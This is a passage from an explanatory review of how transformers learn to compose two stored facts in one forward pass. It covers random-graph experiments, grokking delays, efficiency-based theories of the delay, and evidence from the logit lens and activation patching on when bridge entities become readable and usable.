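# Delayed formation of latent two-hop reasoning circuits in transformers

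## Two-hop questions and what it takes to answer them in one forward pass

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. During training it stores many facts in its weights, and it can usually recall them one at a time, but combining them is harder. A model that completes "Barack's wife is" with "Michelle", and "Michelle was born in" with "1964", may still get "Barack's wife was born in" wrong unless it writes down "Michelle" first. Researchers call the ability to answer without this written step latent multi-hop reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) defines it as recalling and composing learned single facts internally to answer a question that needs several. Small transformers can acquire this ability, though often long after they have memorised their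 training data, a pattern called delayed generalisation or grokking. Language models that learn invented facts through extra training can fail at it completely, a failure called the two-hop curse.

### From text to an answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers, according to nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020). Each layer computes an adjustment to each vector it receives and adds it to that vector. A hidden state is the vector at one position in the text after a given layer. After the top layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a score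 for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

A layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately and seems to hold most of the stored facts. Causal masking in these models prevents attention from using later positions, so the hidden state at "wife" depends on "Barack's wife" and on nothing that comes after it. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that this state is therefore the same whether the text goes on to ask for her name or for her year of birth. Training on the single fact shapes the same state that the longer question has to use.

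A forward pass is one trip from the bottom layer to the top, and it produces one token. Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and rightwards along the text, never back down. Chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its intermediate steps, gets around this. Once the model has written "Michelle", that token enters at the bottom of the next pass, and the model only has to answer a single-fact question. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe the written text as the only route from later layers back to earlier ones in a standard transformer. They also put an upper bound on the number of elementary steps, such as additions, that can follow one another without passing through a readable token. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the bound is 4,490. A fact lookup takes many such steps, so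 the bound doesn't show how many lookups fit into a pass, but it gives no reason to think that two are too many. The position of the facts in the layers is a tighter constraint.

### Head, bridge and tail

The Barack example and the usual names for its parts come from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). "Barack" is the head, "wife" the first relation, "Michelle" the bridge, "born in" the second relation and "1964" the tail. An atomic fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. If (h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) are both atomic facts, the answer to the two-hop question (h, r₁, r₂) is t. The bridge b appears in neither the question nor the answer.

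A model that composes the two facts in one pass would work roughly as follows. In the lower layers, at the position of "wife", it looks up who Barack married and adds a representation of Michelle to the hidden state. Attention carries this representation to the end of the question, where "born in" specifies what to look up next. The upper layers then retrieve Michelle's year of birth. The two lookups and the link between them form a composition circuit.

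The model must do the two lookups in order, because the second needs the result of the first. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) describe how this can fail in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. Suppose a model stores "Barack's wife is Michelle" in layer 20 and "Michelle was born in 1964" in layer 10. By the time Michelle is represented in the hidden state, the forward pass is already beyond the layer that stores her birth year. If facts were stored in random layers, a pair would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues treat half as a lower bound on the accuracy to expect if order were the only obstacle, since models may store some facts more than once.

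For a single-fact question, it hardly matters which layer holds the fact, because a lookup in layer 10 or layer 20 finishes before the top layer. Correctly completing "Michelle was born in" is therefore not evidence that a model holds the fact in a late enough layer to use it as a second hop. A fact that has to serve as both a first and a second hop may need two copies, one in an earlier layer and one in a later layer. Comparison questions don't have this problem. To tell which of two people is older, a model can look up both ages in the same layers and then compare them.

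### Right answers that involve no composition

A correct answer of "1964" proves little by itself, because the model may have read that Barack's wife was born in 1964 and stored that as a single fact. A model that treats all its two-hop training examples this way has found a memorising solution, which fits the data perfectly without ever using a bridge. Testing for two-hop reasoning therefore requires two-hop questions that were not in the training data. Nobody can be sure which questions about public figures those are, so Balesni and colleagues taught their models about invented people. In their data, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. No text from before the experiment could have stated where Russ's spouse was born.

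Shortcuts are harder to exclude. A shortcut lets the model guess the answer from part of the question, even if it has not stored the answer to the whole question. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because the phrase often appears near the actress's name (a subject-object shortcut), or because it is a common way to finish any sentence about a country (a relation-object shortcut). One check is to delete part of the question. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, asked models for "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" and discarded the question if the model also answered Yoko Ono to "the spouse of the performer" or "the spouse of Imagine".

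Yang and colleagues thought that this left subject-object shortcuts open. The worry is reasonable, because an association too weak to answer a shortened, slightly odd sentence could still make the difference in the full one. They kept a deletion check much like Biran's and added a second filter, which dropped every question whose head and answer appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. In an older set of questions about celebrities, they found that the head and answer shared at least one document for 85% of the questions. Appearing together doesn't show that a model took the shortcut, so the document filter surely discards some questions that models answer without it. The filter is also approximate, since most developers keep their training data private. The Barack example would fail it, so that example can't be used to test composition, though it is good for explaining it.

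Composing facts given in the prompt is yet another task. If the prompt contains "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", the model can attend to both sentences directly. It has to combine the facts but not retrieve them from its weights, so the order in which its layers store facts doesn't matter. Success on this task counts as reasoning but is weak evidence that the model can chain stored facts. Experimenters can rule out this kind of composition by keeping both facts out of the prompt.

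All these checks test only the model's behavior. Changing its hidden state can provide more direct evidence. If the model uses Michelle as the intermediate step, then replacing her representation with another person's should change the answer to the one for that person.

The standard measure of failure is the compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues introduced. Among two-hop questions for which a model answers both underlying single-fact questions correctly, the gap is the share it still gets wrong. If a model knows both facts for 600 questions and answers 240 of them correctly, its gap is 360 out of 600, or 60%. Yang and colleagues report the complement, the share the model gets right, as latent composability, after removing questions that the model could guess and answers in which it wrote out the bridge. Without such filtering, shortcuts make the gap look smaller than it is. Each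 model also knows different facts and so faces a different set of questions. Yang and colleagues therefore compare models only on questions whose single facts all of them know.

### The random-graph laboratory

Most of what researchers know about when composition forms comes from small transformers trained from scratch on artificial facts. Wang and colleagues introduced the setup that other studies follow. They generate a random graph in which the points are entities and the arrows are relations. Each entity gets 20 relations, chosen at random from a set of 200, and each relation leads to another random entity. With 2,000 entities, this gives 40,000 atomic facts. Every entity and relation is a single token, so the counterpart of "Barack's wife was born in" is three tokens long, and the model, an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer, has to predict the fourth. Because the graph is random, no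 entities tend to appear together the way some celebrities and countries do in ordinary text.

Researchers then split the atomic facts into two groups. In-distribution facts, 95% of the total, appear in training both on their own and as links in two-hop examples, while the other 5%, the out-of-distribution facts, appear only on their own. The training set contains all the atomic facts plus a random portion of the two-hop questions built from in-distribution facts. The size of that portion is an important setting, which researchers express as the inferred-to-atomic ratio, the number of two-hop training examples divided by the number of in-distribution atomic facts. At a ratio of 7.2, one of the values Wang and colleagues used, the model trains on about 274,000 of roughly 720,000 possible two-hop examples, and the rest are available for testing.

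Either hop can come from either group, so there are four kinds of test question. Ye and colleagues label each kind with two letters, one for the first hop and one for the second, where I means in-distribution and O means out-of-distribution.

| Test type | How training used "Barack's wife is Michelle" | How training used "Michelle was born in 1964" |
|---|---|---|
| II | alone and in chains | alone and in chains |
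| OI | only alone | alone and in chains |
| IO | alone and in chains | only alone |
| OO | only alone | only alone |

Even an II question pairs two facts that the model never saw together in training, though it saw each of them in other chains. Wang and colleagues tested only II and OO questions. Testing the mixed types as well makes it possible to tell which of the two hops failed, which can't be determined from a failure on OO alone.

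"Out-of-distribution" here means only that the model never trained on a chain containing the fact. The name is misleading because in machine learning it usually suggests unfamiliar material, such as photographs from a camera the model has never encountered. Here the model has trained on every out-of-distribution fact on its own and can recite it. The entities and relations are also familiar, since both groups of facts share them, and Michelle may appear in hundreds of training chains through her other relations.

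The setting is artificial in a way that affects how far its results generalize. Zhang and Chen (2026, *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*) note that such experiments train the model to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token of their training text.

### Reading and replacing hidden states

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced, is a way to read a hidden state partway up the stack. It skips the remaining layers and converts that state directly into scores over the vocabulary, using the same procedure the model applies to its final hidden state. Applied to a middle layer at "wife", it might give "Michelle" the highest score. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports this type of pattern. By layer 5 the bridge has a high probability at the first relation, and above that layer the answer's probability starts to rise at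 the second relation.

The lens can miss information that a model represents. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it works poorly on several model families, partly because layers may represent the same thing in different ways. Biran and colleagues used another decoding method to recover bridge entities from early layers where the entity was not among the lens's top tokens. The model may also not use a bridge that the lens finds. Ye and colleagues could read bridges from small transformers that did not yet answer unseen two-hop questions. The order in which entities become readable is also not a reliable guide to the order of computation, at least in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a related decoding method on four-hop questions in Meta's Llama 3 8B. On average,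 they could read the final answer at around layer 4 and the first bridge only between layers 5 and 6. They saw no such reversal in two-hop questions.

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state matters by replacing it. One runs the model on "Bill's wife was born in", whose answer is 1947, and saves the hidden state at "wife" in some layer. Then one runs "Barack's wife was born in", replaces the state at the same token and layer with the saved one, and lets the pass continue. If the output changes from 1964 to 1947, the later layers were using information from that state. Wang and colleagues do this over many examples and take the fraction of changed answers as the strength of the connection. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of patching matters. Putting a state from a corrupted prompt into a working run tests whether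 the original state was necessary, while putting a working state into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, and neither result implies the other.

Patching also has limitations. It traces only what differs between the two prompts, so the Bill and Barack experiment can't show which parts of the model handle "born in". A backup component can take over when a patch disables the usual one, which makes the usual one look less important than it is. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of corruption method and measure can change the conclusions.

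A changed answer also doesn't establish what the state contained, because the state at "wife" could carry Barack's name just as well as Michelle's. Ye and colleagues narrow this down by patching between questions with different second relations. If the state at "wife" in "Barack's wife was born in" works as a stand-in for Michelle, patching it into "Bill's wife had the maiden name" should change the output from Rodham to Robinson, which answers neither original question.

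## Composition that appears long after memorisation

Generalisation is delayed when a model gets its training examples right long before it can handle new examples of the same kind. The delay can be measured as the number of training steps between when accuracy on the training examples first reaches a threshold, say 99%, and when accuracy on unseen examples does. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, also track when the model has learned the useful feature in the data, because accuracy on unseen examples can stay low for some time after that. A long delay is called grokking, but there is no agreed minimum length. Power and colleagues discovered the effect in small networks that learned tasks such as modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

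Wang and colleagues found the same pattern for chains of facts. They used the random-graph setup described earlier, with 2,000 entities, an inferred-to-atomic ratio of 7.2 and a weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the training examples counteract this. After about 14,000 steps, the model got over 99% of its training examples right, including both atomic facts and two-hop questions. Until then, its accuracy on unseen in-distribution questions had never exceeded 9.2%. This accuracy kept rising with further training and was nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps. At 512 examples per step, memorisation took about 23 passes through the training set and reliable composition took over 1,100. Accuracy on questions built from out-of-distribution facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

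A score of 9.2% is low but far above chance. Guessing among all entities would be right 0.05% of the time, and guessing among the roughly 200 entities that a given second relation leads to would be right about 0.5% of the time. So the model could probably compose some facts by the time it finished memorising, but it became reliable only later. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports the same delayed rise in a rerun at the same ratio with eight times as many examples per step.

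### More two-hop examples, shorter delays

Wang and colleagues then varied the ratio while keeping the number of entities fixed. The higher the ratio, the sooner the model could answer unseen questions. At a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7% accuracy on them before it had finished fitting its training data. When the ratio is that high, accuracy on unseen questions rises about as fast as accuracy on the training data, so there is less need for extended training. The architecture was the same throughout, so the factor of 50 is not a fixed property of the transformer. Fitting the training data took somewhat longer at higher ratios, but never more than 25,000 steps.

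The ratio is the average number of training chains in which an in-distribution fact serves as the first hop, and also the average number in which it serves as the second. Its maximum is about 19, because each in-distribution fact leads to an entity with about 19 in-distribution facts of its own (95% of 20). A ratio of 18 therefore uses nearly all the possible two-hop questions. The columns after the first in this table are calculations from Wang and colleagues' figures, not results they report.

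| Ratio | Two-hop training examples | Share of all possible two-hop questions | Second relations that two routes to the same bridge share in training, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 28% | 1.5 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% | 2.7 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 47% | 4.3 |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | 66% | 8.4 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 95% | 17.1 |

The last column uses an idea from Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" both lead to Michelle. A model can discover that the two phrases are interchangeable if it sees both followed by "was born in" with the answer 1964. It can then work out Malia's mother's maiden name from a training example about Barack's wife's maiden name. Each second-hop relation that the two phrases share in training is more evidence that they are interchangeable. In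 Wang and colleagues' graph, the expected number of these shared relations is the square of the ratio, divided by 19, so raising the ratio from 7.2 to 18 multiplies that number by about six. The column understates the evidence because their models also train on the atomic facts, from which they can learn directly that both phrases lead to Michelle.

Chang and colleagues tested whether this evidence predicts when a model learns to answer a question. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model for 50,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on random two-hop tasks and sorted the unseen questions by how much evidence the training set held for each. Accuracy improved much sooner on questions with a lot of evidence. It improved late on questions with little evidence and stayed at chance on questions with none. A single accuracy curve therefore averages over questions with very different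 delays.

Every entity in Wang and colleagues' experiments has 20 relations, so a higher ratio of two-hop examples to facts also means that the training set covers a larger share of the possible questions. Their experiments therefore can't show which of the two matters. Chang and colleagues' data help to separate them. They measured how many two-hop examples a model needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen questions within 100 epochs of reaching 99% on its training data. This number grew as the number of entities to the power 2.26, close to the exponent of between 2 and 2.5 that they had proved for an idealised learner. In their task, doubling the number of entities makes four times as many facts and eight times as many possible questions. The exponent implies that the model then needs about 4.8 times as many training examples, which is 1.2 times as many per fact but only 0.6 times the share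 of possible questions. The number of examples per fact stays much closer to constant, so it looks like the better predictor.

These results also qualify one of Wang and colleagues' conclusions. Wang and colleagues varied the number of entities at a fixed ratio of 9 and found that the gap between the training and test curves, measured in epochs, barely changed. They concluded that grokking depends on the distribution of the data, not its size. In Chang and colleagues' task, however, the requirement per fact rises slowly with size. This may be because adding entities to that task gives every existing entity more facts, while each entity in Wang and colleagues' graph still has 20. Wang and colleagues' conclusion about size probably holds only for graphs that grow without getting denser.

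The benefit of extra two-hop examples also appears when models learn to predict every token of their training text. Zhang and Chen increased the number of two-hop sentences from 10,000 to 20,000, or from two to four per atomic fact. This raised their baseline models' accuracy on in-distribution questions but not on out-of-distribution ones. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers. Adding two-hop training examples for facts that the model otherwise saw only on their own cut training from a million steps to about 300,000. In another of their runs, accuracy rose late even though the model was not retrieving the bridge entity, so a late rise doesn't prove that a composition circuit has formed.

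### Model size, weight decay and names

In Wang and colleagues' experiments at ratios of 5.4, 9 and 18, larger models needed fewer steps but otherwise showed the same pattern. Chang and colleagues found nearly the same exponent for GPT-2 models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Neither result suggests that a larger model can make up for missing two-hop examples.

Prolonged training can make larger models worse at a related task. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025), a separate group, Wang, Tan and colleagues, trained models on knowledge graphs with missing facts, then tested whether they could infer the missing facts that followed from the rest. Above a certain size, larger models could match the best result but not beat it, and with prolonged training they could overfit and get worse. These results don't contradict the two-hop findings, because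 models in this task must work out which rule applies, whereas a two-hop question names both relations. But they make it unsafe to assume that more training after memorisation always helps.

In Wang and colleagues' runs at a ratio of 9, the stronger the weight decay, the shorter the delay. Names made of several tokens lengthened it. Real names usually consist of several tokens, and different people share some of them, so Wang and colleagues gave each entity a first and a last name from a limited stock. With 50 names of each kind, 40 entities shared each first name. The model always generalised eventually, but it did so later when more entities shared a name, probably because it had more to pass from the first lookup to the second. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on hidden states, and it identified the bridge's second token increasingly well during the delay and perfectly by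 the end. Models trained on ordinary text regularly have to do this extra work, so delays measured with single-token names are probably too short.

### Why the composing solution wins

Wang and colleagues explain the late switch with an argument from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. It has three premises:

1. The network can fit the training data in two ways, one that generalises and one that only memorises.
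2. The generalising way is more efficient, meaning that it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights.
3. The network learns the generalising way more slowly.

If all three hold, the network memorises first. Even after it answers every training example correctly, more confident answers still lower the loss. This makes the weights grow, while weight decay shrinks them. Training therefore gradually strengthens the mechanism that gives more confident answers for weights of the same size, and weakens the other. Both mechanisms answer the training examples correctly, so training accuracy stays the same during the change.

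Varma and colleagues tested this on modular addition with one-layer transformers. Only the memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, which implies a critical training-set size below which memorising is more efficient. As they had predicted, a network that had already generalised went back to memorising when they continued training it on a small enough part of its data. That reversal would be hard to explain if generalising were always the better solution.

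Wang and colleagues compare how many facts each solution to two-hop questions has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, the memorising solution stores 40,000 atomic facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, about 314,000 items. The composing solution stores the 40,000 atomic facts for the first hop and a second copy of those that training uses as second hops. That makes at most 80,000 items, or 78,000 if the second copy excludes the out-of-distribution facts, which never appear as second hops. The memorising solution is about four times as large. At a ratio of 18, it stores 724,000 items and is over nine times as large, while the composing solution stays the same size.

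The count also explains why data size has only a small effect. Doubling the number of entities at a fixed ratio doubles both totals, so the storage one solution needs relative to the other doesn't change. In modular addition, by contrast, a new training example increases what a memorising network must store without increasing what a generalising one needs.

At low ratios the advantage almost disappears. With one two-hop example for every two atomic facts, the memorising solution for a random graph of this size would store 59,000 items and the composing solution about 55,000. That saving might be too small to offset the circuitry that links the two lookups, which the count leaves out. The count is also only a rough substitute for the size of the weights, which is what weight decay acts on.

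### Why it comes late

The efficiency argument does little to explain the timing, because it assumes that the network learns the generalising solution more slowly. Varma and colleagues ran a simulation in which they could set the learning speed of each mechanism. They got the usual delay when the generalising mechanism was slow, but test loss fell along with training loss when the speeds were equal. They list the cause of the slower learning as an open question. They also acknowledge that their explanation relies on weight decay, although grokking sometimes occurs without it.

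Several theories from 2026 try to supply the missing timing. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), Truong, Truong and colleagues treat the delay as the time that weight decay needs to shrink the large weights of a memorising solution to the size of the generalising one. This gives

delay ∝ (1 / ηλ) × ln(V_mem / V_gen),

where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay, and V the sum of the squared weights in each solution. Delays in modular arithmetic followed the predicted dependence on all three quantities. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives a similar dependence on learning rate and weight decay for linear models and finds it in modular addition too. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that delayed generalisation occurs even in ridge regression, a linear model with weight decay, and that the right settings can remove it.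 A long delay therefore doesn't require a network to discover any hidden mechanism.

None of these theories was tested on two-hop facts, but Wang and colleagues' settings allow a rough check. A learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1 make 1/ηλ equal to 100,000 steps. Truong and colleagues measured values of V_mem / V_gen between 7.5 and 28.5 in modular arithmetic. With those values and a constant of proportionality of one, the formula would give a delay of 200,000 to 335,000 steps. The observed delay was nearly 700,000 steps, so the estimate has about the right order of magnitude. The formula also fits the finding that stronger weight decay shortens the delay.

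The formula fits the effect of the ratio badly. If the number of stored items indicates the size of the weights, the gap between the two solutions widens as the ratio rises, so the formula gives a longer delay at a ratio of 18 than at 7.2. In the experiments, the delay gets shorter as the ratio rises. The formula measures the delay from the end of memorisation, but at a ratio of 18 the model can already compose by then. A good account of the timing therefore has to include how fast composition develops during memorisation.

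Gning and Dohmatob's model does include this. It has one weak but perfectly reliable feature and many noise features, which carry no information about the answer but allow the model to memorise the training examples. The weight on the reliable feature is a product of two parameters, u and v. Each parameter changes at a rate proportional to the other, so when both start small, growth is slow at first. (Varma and colleagues used the same device to make one mechanism slow in their simulation.) Without weight decay, and once the noise weights have settled, the contribution θ of the reliable feature grows approximately as

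dθ/dt = 2εq · θ(1 − θ),

where ε is the strength of the feature and q the share of the variation in the answers that the noise features can't fit. The better the model can memorise, the smaller q is, and the more slowly the reliable feature grows, because memorisation has removed most of the errors that would drive its growth. The delay occurs without weight decay, and too much weight decay can prevent generalisation altogether.

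This may explain the effect of the ratio. More two-hop examples take longer to memorise, so errors persist for longer and can strengthen the composing solution. The model has no facts or hops in it, so this is an analogy, though a fairly natural one, because the lookup that retrieves the bridge and the lookup that uses it are each of little use for two-hop questions without the other. Measuring the two lookups separately during training would test this more directly than any accuracy curve.

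### Raising the ratio on real text

Ordinary text contains few two-hop statements for each fact. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) puts the ratio at about 0.5 in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Writing more questions about the same facts raises the ratio, but the paper shows that in a large random graph the expected ratio can't exceed the average number of facts per entity. The 19 in Wang and colleagues' graph is the same kind of limit. Real knowledge graphs have few facts per entity, so one has to add facts as well as questions.

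GPT-4o and o1-mini generated additional facts and questions for the training data, and some of the added facts were allowed to be false. For composition questions, the data grew from 200 atomic facts and 100 two-hop questions to 800 and 5,000, raising the ratio of questions to facts from 0.5 to 6.25. For comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, it grew from 120 facts and 60 questions to 1,000 and 8,000, raising the ratio from 0.5 to 8. An eight-layer GPT-2-style model was then trained from scratch for up to 300,000 steps.

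| Facts given as short triples | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy without added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100% | 96% | 59% |
| Composition | 93% | 7% | 3% |

The 95–100% accuracy that Abramov and colleagues highlight is thus mainly a result about comparison, which doesn't require the model to use the result of one lookup in another. Accuracy on out-of-distribution comparison questions jumped late in training, but accuracy on composition did not. The 93% accuracy on in-distribution composition could come from chaining facts, but Abramov and colleagues take it as a sign that the model memorised patterns it had seen. They leave a closer look at the hidden states on such data to future work. Guessing is also easier with real relations than in a random graph, since a question about someone's nationality has a limited number of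 plausible answers.

Other limits concern how far the result carries over. The figures come from the best of three runs, though the runs differed by only one or two percentage points. The graph was also tiny, with 800 facts. When Abramov and colleagues replaced the short triples with full Wikipedia paragraphs in the comparison task, the model learned more slowly and gained less on out-of-distribution questions. They also treat a ratio of about 3.6 as a threshold for grokking, whereas Wang and colleagues report only that generalisation gets faster as the ratio rises. A model that fails at a low ratio might have needed either more two-hop examples or more training steps.

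## Which part of the circuit forms first

Accuracy curves show when a model starts to answer unseen two-hop questions, but not what changes inside it before then. To track those changes, researchers apply the logit lens and activation patching to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved throughout training. Wang and colleagues did this for the random-graph task. Their results suggest that the model learns to look up the bridge early in training but learns to use it only late. Later experiments only partly support this. The bridge does become readable early, but for a long time the model represents it differently depending on which facts led to it, so the first lookup also remains incomplete during that time.

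### The finished circuit

After the delay, Wang and colleagues' eight-layer model answers "Barack's wife was born in" much as outlined earlier. Up to layer 5, it looks up Michelle at "wife" and, at "born in", passes the second relation to later layers without using it. The layers above 5 combine Michelle with that relation and retrieve 1964.

They identified these steps with 300 two-hop questions from the training set of a model with 2,000 entities and an inferred-to-atomic ratio of 9. They patched every position in layers 1 to 7, taking each replacement state from a question that differed only in the token at that position and had a different answer. The layer-5 state at "Barack" hardly affected the answer, so the model no longer needs the name by that point. Changing "Barack" or "wife" also did not affect the layer-5 state at "born in". The model therefore combines the two halves of the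 question only in the layers above layer 5.

### What changed during the delay

Because these were training questions, the model answered them correctly at every checkpoint from the end of memorisation onwards. Any later change in the hidden states is therefore a change in how the model gets its answer.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to read the bridge at "wife" in layer 5. They scored the result by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the bridge is always the top token and one half if it is always second. The score was high at the end of memorisation and stayed high. At the end of memorisation, replacing the state at "wife" rarely changed the answer, but the effect of replacing it then grew smoothly, without reversals, and was much stronger by the end of training. The second relation also became easier to read at "born in" in layer 5.

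Wang and colleagues conclude that the memorising model mostly mapped the question's three tokens directly to the answer. It represented Michelle at "wife" but made little use of that representation. During the delay, the second lookup gradually formed in the upper layers. The change at "born in" fits this account, because a composing model has to preserve the second relation until the bridge entity is available, while a memorising model can start producing the stored answer in lower layers.

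The bridge becomes readable only after some training, however. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* applied the lens to earlier checkpoints of a similar model. After 3,000 steps, the answer already had a substantial probability while the bridge was still unclear. After 100,000 steps, when the model could answer unseen in-distribution questions, the pattern matched that of the final model.

### Hidden progress

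The growing effect of the bridge is an example of hidden progress, a measurable internal change that accuracy reflects poorly. The term comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which trained networks to compute the parity of a few bits in a longer string (whether an even or odd number of them are on) without telling the networks which bits mattered. The error stayed flat for most of training and then dropped suddenly, but the paper showed that training had been strengthening the right solution all along. If the networks had been searching at random, some of the million runs should have succeeded almost immediately, and none did.

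Accuracy can miss such progress because an answer counts as correct only when it is the most probable one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a model whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question. Its accuracy can still be zero if one wrong answer remains slightly more probable each time. The change that Wang and colleagues found is even harder to detect, because the probability of the right answer on a training question needn't change much when the model starts producing that answer in a different way.

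In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard for hidden progress measures, which should change before the visible jump, vary more smoothly, and be causally linked to it. They studied one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113 and generalised after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The trained network represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation, using five main frequencies. They then tested earlier checkpoints with only those frequencies and with those frequencies removed. Performance on both tests changed steadily before accuracy on unseen sums jumped. They divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, in which weight decay removes what the network had memorised. The jump came during cleanup, after the network had learned the general method.

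By this standard, the two-hop evidence is incomplete. The effect of the bridge state grows smoothly and is causal by construction, but Wang and colleagues don't show that it grows before accuracy on unseen questions does. The two may rise together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also notes that such measures are generally limited because researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and apply them to earlier checkpoints. Studies of two-hop circuits focus on layer 5 because the finished model represents the bridge there, so they could miss a different, temporary mechanism that the model used earlier in training.

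### Readable long before it is usable

Ye and colleagues directly tested whether the model can use a bridge that is readable from its hidden states. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model at a ratio of 7.2 and divided its training into three phases. In the first, the model memorises its training data. In the second, it learns to answer unseen questions built from in-distribution facts. In the third, it also learns to answer questions whose first hop is an out-of-distribution fact. In each phase, they tried to read the bridge from the layer-5 state at the first relation. They either applied the logit lens directly to that state or inserted the state into another, randomly chosen question and let the remaining layers process it before reading the bridge.

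| Source of the bridge | Method | Memorisation | Unseen in-distribution chains | Chains with an out-of-distribution first hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution fact | read directly | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| In-distribution fact | after the remaining layers | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Out-of-distribution fact | read directly | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| Out-of-distribution fact | after the remaining layers | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

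Even the lowest of these figures is far above chance, yet in the memorisation phase the model could answer hardly any unseen two-hop questions.

Ye and colleagues also ran the patching test described earlier, which moves the bridge into a question with a different second relation. They counted a patch as successful only if the model gave the exact answer for the inserted person. During memorisation, the success rate was close to zero at every layer and position. In the later phases the patching worked, mainly at the first relation in the middle layers.

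The bridge is readable so early because causal masking gives the single fact and the two-hop question the same state at "wife". The model has to produce "Michelle" from that state to complete the single fact. Once it has memorised the fact, Michelle must therefore be readable in the top layer at "wife" in every two-hop question that begins the same way, even if no other part of the model ever uses that state. Finding the bridge there is good evidence that the model has memorised the first fact, but not that it has begun to compose.

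To test what happens without this direct training, Ye and colleagues removed some in-distribution atomic facts from the training set but kept the two-hop examples that depended on them. The model was never trained to produce "Michelle" after "Barack's wife", though it had seen other single facts whose answer was Michelle. It eventually learned to produce the missing bridges anyway, but only when it also learned to answer unseen two-hop questions.

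Wang and colleagues' results with two-token names support the same conclusion. With such names, single-fact training requires the state at "wife" to predict only the bridge's first token, since the model predicts the second token one position later. The second token became readable at "wife" only gradually, during the delay. Because first names are shared, a composing model needs the whole name at that position, so this gradual rise is probably a better sign of the developing circuit than the early readability of single-token bridges. A readable bridge may not even be necessary for composition. When Ye and colleagues left out all the in-distribution atomic facts, the bridges became partly readable and then less so, while accuracy on unseen questions kept rising.

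Causal masking also guarantees only that the bridge is readable in the top layer, which is too late for a second lookup. How early it appears depends on the fact and the model. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) examined an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on the same kind of graph. They could read in-distribution bridges at around layer 5, but out-of-distribution ones only from layer 7. Ye and colleagues eventually read nearly all out-of-distribution bridges at layer 5, so the difference may be due to training time. Their figures for the memorisation phase suggest that many of those lookups were still incomplete at layer 5. The remaining layers produced the bridge in only 83.7% of cases, whereas they should have done so nearly every time if the layer-5 state had already contained everything needed to name it.

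Kohli and colleagues also studied a model that runs the same four layers twice. During memorisation, it gave correct two-hop answers, but they couldn't reliably read the bridge until the model began to answer unseen questions. The early, stable bridge that Wang and colleagues found is therefore not a general feature of transformers that learn this task. This result is compatible with the argument from causal masking if the bridge was missing only in the lower part of the stack, or if the model was still learning some of the single facts.

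### The same bridge in different questions

If patching a bridge from one question into another fails, the later layers may not use the bridge, or they may be unable to use it because its representation is tied to the original question. Patching alone can't distinguish these explanations, so Ye and colleagues compared the representations directly.

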